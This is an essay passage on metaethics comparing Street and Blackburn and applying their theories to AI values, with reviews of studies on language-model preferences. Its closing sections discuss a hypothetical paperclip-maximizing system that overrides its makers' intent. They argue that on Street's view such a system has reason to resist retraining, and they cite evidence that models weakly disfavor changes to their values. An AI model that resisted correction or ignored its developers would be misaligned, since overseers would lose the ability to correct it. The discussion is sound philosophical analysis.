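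*Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) argues that the realism Williamson develops in that book is practically insufficient, even if it is true. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. Another community has a word, "ought-twin", that guides its choices as "ought" guides ours but refers to a different property, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. We could know both facts and still wonder which to act on. It doesn't help to say that we ought to do what we ought to do, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin to do. On Clarke-Doane's view, then, even complete knowledge of the moral truth doesn't settle what to do.

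Clarke-Doane considers four replies. One is that people can know what they ought to do without being moved to do it, but his question is about how to decide, not about what motivates us. Another is that our "ought" might refer to a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in the world. He borrows Matti Eklund's answer that if the food one community calls "tasty" happened to share a chemical element, that wouldn't show that the community had better taste. And if "natural" is itself a word of praise, it will have an alternative counterpart, just as "ought" does.

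A realist could also deny that there are any twin properties. Clarke-Doane responds with Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it." The realist's last reply is that knowing what one ought to do simply is settling what to do. If "settling" refers to a factual relation, it too has a twin, and we can ask which relation to care about. If it expresses a commitment, the realist has conceded that something other than knowledge of a fact settles what to do. Clarke-Doane concludes that only non-cognitivists, such as expressivists, avoid the problem, and only if they treat "What ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. They avoid it because answering that question ends in an intention, and nobody can both do a thing and not do it.

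This helps Blackburn with one part of the comparison, whether the nation of Caligulas disagrees with us. If the Caligulas use their word to settle what to do, he can translate it as "good" and say that they do disagree with us, although the two words refer to different properties. Williamson has to say that they don't. But people can settle what to do and still settle it badly. Caligula's deliberation ends in an intention, as ours does, even when he intends to torture someone.

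The argument also affects Street, at least if facts about a person's reasons are facts about what follows from that person's values. Caligula could know what follows from his present values and what follows from the values he had as a child, and still ask which to act on. Street can answer that someone who really judges that he has conclusive reason to do something no longer faces that question, like her traveler who is committed to boarding the plane. That seems right, but then his judgment, which is a practical state of mind, settles the question, and not the fact that makes the judgment true.

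### What remains of the disagreement

Minimalists might also give "explains" and "consists in" a minimal reading, so that Blackburn could use these words as freely as he uses "true". We could still find out what each verdict depends on by asking which discoveries would change it. Suppose we learn that Caligula has always loved his sister, and that she will die unless the torture stops. Street would have to say that Caligula had a reason to stop all along. Blackburn already thought he had a reason to stop, and has only learned of a way to persuade him. Suppose instead we learn that the victims are actors who feel nothing. Blackburn would withdraw his main complaint about what Caligula is doing, but not about what Caligula enjoys. Street would conclude that Caligula has no reason to go on, since he wants real suffering.

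Street and Blackburn also differ about whether the word "reason" refers to a standpoint. For Street, it refers to the agent's, so whether something is a reason for Caligula depends on Caligula's standpoint and not the speaker's, just as whether something is an antidote for a patient depends on what the patient has swallowed. For Blackburn, it doesn't refer to any standpoint. We use our own standards when we say that someone has a reason, but we aren't talking about those standards, any more than we are talking about our eyesight when we say that a wall is white.

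This makes a practical difference with Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Suppose his surgeon could move his agonizing Tuesday operation to Wednesday without telling him, and it would be less painful then. On Street's theory, the surgeon's own values determine whether she has reason to do this. If she cares only about how much he suffers, she should move it. If she also cares about helping patients do what they have reason to do, his reasons count against moving it, provided nothing else he values favors Wednesday. Either way, she couldn't truthfully tell him afterwards that he had most reason to choose Wednesday himself.

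On Blackburn's theory, she could tell him that. She might still leave the appointment alone, because she thinks people should be free to make bad choices about their own bodies. In that case she would be weighing what he wants. She can't first find out what reasons he has and then ask how much they should matter to her, since a claim about his reasons would already express her own view of what should count for him.

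## Applying both theories to the values of an AI system

Philosophers can stipulate that Caligula's values are coherent, but not that an existing AI system's are. Before asking whether its values are mistaken, we have to find out whether it has any. For Street, having values means having a standpoint made up of judgments about reasons, and for Blackburn, it means having a sensibility that produces attitudes. A settled response isn't enough for either, since a thermostat responds to cold in a settled way without disapproving of it.

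Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from huge amounts of text and then from feedback on their answers. Nobody designed the following experiments to test Street's theory or Blackburn's, so applying the results to either theory requires a further inference.

### Do language models choose consistently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers also asked each question with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the predicted probability of choosing x over y is:

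P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average is one unit higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

A single set of scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, was below 1 percent. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

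Some of these values were disturbing. The choices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that such results depend on how one asks. When they had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favored some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. In another test, on five models, reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries.

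A person can sincerely believe that all lives count equally and still favor some nationalities when forced to choose. Street could test that person's choices against the principle, as she would test Marta's refusal to help foreigners against her concern about suffering. But if a model's answer depends on the format of the question, there may be no judgment to test. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies a similar standard to choices between short-term and long-term rewards. A model that changes its choice when the options are reordered is responding to "surface form" and has not expressed a preference. Among 30 models, some changed their answers by more than 20 percentage points when the scenario was reframed, while others hardly changed.

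### One standpoint or several?

Inconsistent answers might come from random variation around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven models that anyone can download. If a model has one ranking with random noise, and it chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

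Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model combines several consistent rankings. Suppose it answers from one of three, each a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. The individual rankings are consistent, but together they produce a cycle.

One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, while the estimates were 3.86 rankings for GPT-OSS 20B and 2.57 for human respondents. But needing several rankings doesn't necessarily mean having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B's answers about which American cities have more people, a question of fact, took nearly five rankings to describe, although the method is less reliable at around five. Consistency also varies with the subject. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026),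 eight models' preferences about films violated a weaker consistency rule in 3.8 to 12.7 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for coin flips.

Street's rule that deeper values prevail applies to conflicts within one standpoint. If a model does have several sets of values, and each set is a separate standpoint, the model may have no single set of reasons, and a conclusion that follows from one standpoint may not follow from another. This problem doesn't usually arise with people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly describes a model's values as a distribution rather than a fixed point, because the model's answers "swing" when researchers repeat a question.

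Blackburn can criticize such a model without deciding how many standpoints it has. We can think worse of a system that protects the old woman in one conversation and not in the next, as we do of an inconsistent judge. We can call a hiring program unfair even if it has no attitudes. On Street's theory, a program without a standpoint has no reasons and makes no mistakes about them, so we can only criticize the people who use it.

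### Preferring an outcome and working for it

Street's traveler doesn't really judge that she must get to Rome if she sees no reason to board the only plane. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a similar test on seven models. They ranked outcomes by the models' choices, and the rankings predicted further choices with 94.4 percent accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was judged the best. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

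A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was on offer. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is about chance. The models doing the work could have done better, because the panel preferred the work done with an added plea for greater effort 76.8 percent of the time.

This is some evidence that the models were ranking outcomes without taking them as ends. It isn't conclusive, since a conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity receives the prize. The models also weren't indifferent to every consequence. When good work would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. That looks more like an attitude in Blackburn's sense, because the description of a consequence changes what the model does.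 But the researchers chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this response might be a narrow habit.

Even a ranking that guided behavior would leave out much of the information needed to apply both theories. Marta and Ines make the same donations, so a ranking based on their choices wouldn't distinguish them. Yet Street thinks only Marta is mistaken, and Blackburn would find different faults in them. Li (2026) makes a related point in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* about training systems on human preferences, since a record of people's choices may omit their reasons.

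Asking a model about its values doesn't settle whether it has a standpoint or a sensibility. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly revised their own prompts, and some of the values they stated remained stable throughout. GPT-4o kept the same vocabulary of values for more than a hundred rounds, although a blind judge couldn't tell its successive changes apart. Using the same words doesn't guarantee that a model will behave consistently. The evidence so far suggests that some models have fairly consistent preferences about some subjects, but it doesn't establish that they have a standpoint or a sensibility.

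### A system that values only paperclips

Writers on AI often imagine Clippy, a system that values only paperclips. Suppose Clippy clearly has a standpoint, makes no factual or logical mistake, and takes the most effective means to its end. It is like Ann, who counts blades of grass, but has far more power. Its makers learn that it plans to dismantle a town's bridges for their steel. Each theory's implications about Caligula determine what the makers can say to Clippy under that theory.

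On Street's theory, the makers can truthfully tell Clippy that it has a reason to spare any bridge its own delivery trucks need. They can also threaten to switch it off, which gives it a reason to leave the bridges alone if it believes them. But they can't truthfully say that the danger to people crossing the bridges is itself a reason for Clippy to stop. On Blackburn's theory they can say this and call it true, although this won't motivate Clippy to stop.

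The makers also have to decide how to talk about Clippy among themselves. A commenter on the essay *Alienation and meta-ethics* observes that agreeing that Clippy should make paperclips feels very different from agreeing that it wants to. Street can attribute this difference to the word "should", which sounds like approval even where, as with Caligula, she intends none. Blackburn would say that "should" does express approval here, and would reject the claim that Clippy should make paperclips.

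The same commenter thinks Clippy would seem less unlike us if it had a moral theory, because we could then ask whether it would want to be in pain. Perhaps any rational agent that strongly accepted universal principles would arrive at a reasonable morality. But a coherent Clippy could accept the principle that everyone should become raw material for paperclips and apply it to itself, agreeing to be melted down if that would produce more paperclips than keeping its hardware intact.

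Both theories allow the makers to stop Clippy. The makers may also wonder whether they owe it anything, such as a few paperclips before they switch it off. Under both theories, having coherent values isn't enough for Clippy to be owed any. Makers who care about other agents getting what they want have some reason to give Clippy paperclips, and probably a stronger one if it can suffer. On Street's theory, this reason comes from the makers' own values. On Blackburn's, whether they owe Clippy anything is a moral question that they have to answer using their own standards.

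If the makers retrain Clippy to care about people, they change its reasons. As with the former Klansman, Street can't describe this as correcting a mistake about what Clippy previously had reason to do. Blackburn can call the change an improvement in Clippy's values. Street would say that Clippy has reason to resist before the retraining, since a system that cares about people will make fewer paperclips.

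Real models may have a weak preference against changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to disfavor more strongly hypothetical futures in which one of their strong preferences between two outcomes had reversed. They add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes.

Clippy's makers could have prepared for such a conflict by also teaching it to value what they intended. If they wanted a useful office-supply business but accidentally rewarded the number of paperclips, Clippy's plan would then conflict with one of its own values, and Street could call the plan a mistake. But this would work only if the added value was deep enough to override its valuing of paperclips. Otherwise, Street's theory would imply that Clippy should disregard what its makers intended.

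### Training compared with natural selection

AI developers usually have views about cruelty, and they choose training signals partly to produce good conduct, whereas natural selection was not directed at any such goal. This seems to make an AI system's values more trustworthy than ours. An example in Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024), based on Richard Joyce's work, helps to test this. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief might be true by coincidence, but you are no longer justified in holding it.

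If a botanist had designed the pill to pass on what she knew about trees, learning about it might give you more confidence. So a realist has to ask whether developers know enough about morality to resemble the botanist. Suppose that they are right about 80 percent of moral questions with two possible answers, and that training gives the system their answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not it is right. The system will then be right in:

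0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

or 74 percent of cases. The 0.2 × 0.1 covers cases in which the developers are wrong and the system fails to learn their error. Better training can bring the total closer to 80 percent, but the Darwinian dilemma applies to the 80 percent itself. The developers' intentions help to explain how a system came to share their values, and the realist still has to explain why those values are correct.

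Street's theory doesn't require such a match. On her theory, the training signal explains how Clippy came to have its reasons, and the signal's origin doesn't undermine them unless something else Clippy values makes that origin relevant. On Blackburn's theory, we can judge a training method by the sensibility it produces, much as he approves of his own humane upbringing. A system that cares about suffering could likewise be glad that its developers trained it to care. Clippy could be just as glad that its developers rewarded paperclips, and we would have to say that Clippy was wrong to be glad.

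Dale and Saad argue that a system might distrust its training because people chose the training signal. It would know that those people were themselves products of evolution, and that people often influence one another's values without regard to the truth. A strict religious upbringing sometimes backfires similarly when the child concludes that the parents exerted undue influence. Hiding the debunking arguments might not help, because a capable system could notice this and infer that its developers had something to fear.

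### Debunking arguments and alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Dale and Saad point out that if developers use all human preferences, they include those of sadists. They also consider a fallback for people who would prefer to be moral realists. If evolution has left us unable to know moral truths that are independent of our attitudes, perhaps we could assume that morality depends on our attitudes and align AI systems on that basis.

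They reply that a theory isn't credible just because it would make alignment easier. They also think an attitude-dependent theory might not protect alignment from debunking, for three reasons. Evolution might have misled us about the theory itself, a worry that Berker and Shafer-Landau also raise about constructivism. Quasi-realists still have to answer Street's challenge. And a debunking argument may show that a value fails by the attitude-dependent theory's own standard.

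Dale and Saad illustrate the last of these with someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose that moral facts are whatever would survive a certain process of fully informed reflection, and that this belief would not survive it because of how the belief evolved. Evidence that it evolved that way is then evidence against it. This point is sound, but the threat is more limited than the one in Street's dilemma, because the history of the belief matters only through how people would respond to it on reflection. On Street's own theory, learning that scarcity gave our ancestors a horror of waste would undermine someone's belief only if her other values then counted against it. Clippy could therefore read every debunking argument and still have no reason to make fewer paperclips.

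An AI system's view of metaethics might affect how stable its values are. A system that cared about people because it believed in independent moral truths might stop caring if Street's argument convinced it that it couldn't know them. A system that accepted Street's constructivism could keep the same concern without knowing any such truths. That would be reassuring if its values were good, but a system with bad values could keep them in the same way, which would be dangerous.

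Dale and Saad think it is safer for AI systems to change their values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, because a bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one won't make a dangerous system safe. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of them agree. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The copies receive fabricated evidence debunking the belief that early death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against is enough to prevent the killing.

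The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each has a 10 percent chance of voting to kill and the chances are independent, all three will do so in one case in a thousand. If a shared weakness leads them all to the same vote, they could all do so in one case in ten. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable, so copies of one model with different instructions might not be independent enough.

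### Telling a system to be good

Developers could tell a system to act on whatever values the true moral theory endorses, rather than give it a list of values. Dale and Saad call this an indirect normative target. This is attractive because the system might discover its developers' moral errors instead of inheriting them.

If Street is right, the instruction is incomplete, because what someone has reason to do depends on whose standpoint we start from. A system that starts from its own standpoint would obey the instruction by following the values it already has, while one that starts from its developers' standpoint would obey it by working out what follows from their values. Developers with different values could then have reason to build systems that disagree with each other, even if no developer has made a mistake.

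Blackburn can accept the instruction as it stands, since he sees nothing wrong with asking someone to do what is good. But "good" doesn't give the system a description it can check against the world, so it has to decide what is good using the sensibility that training gave it. If it has learned to care about people, it may notice suffering that its developers overlooked and correct them. Clippy might apply "good" to whatever produces the most paperclips, or it might understand exactly what its makers meant and ignore them.
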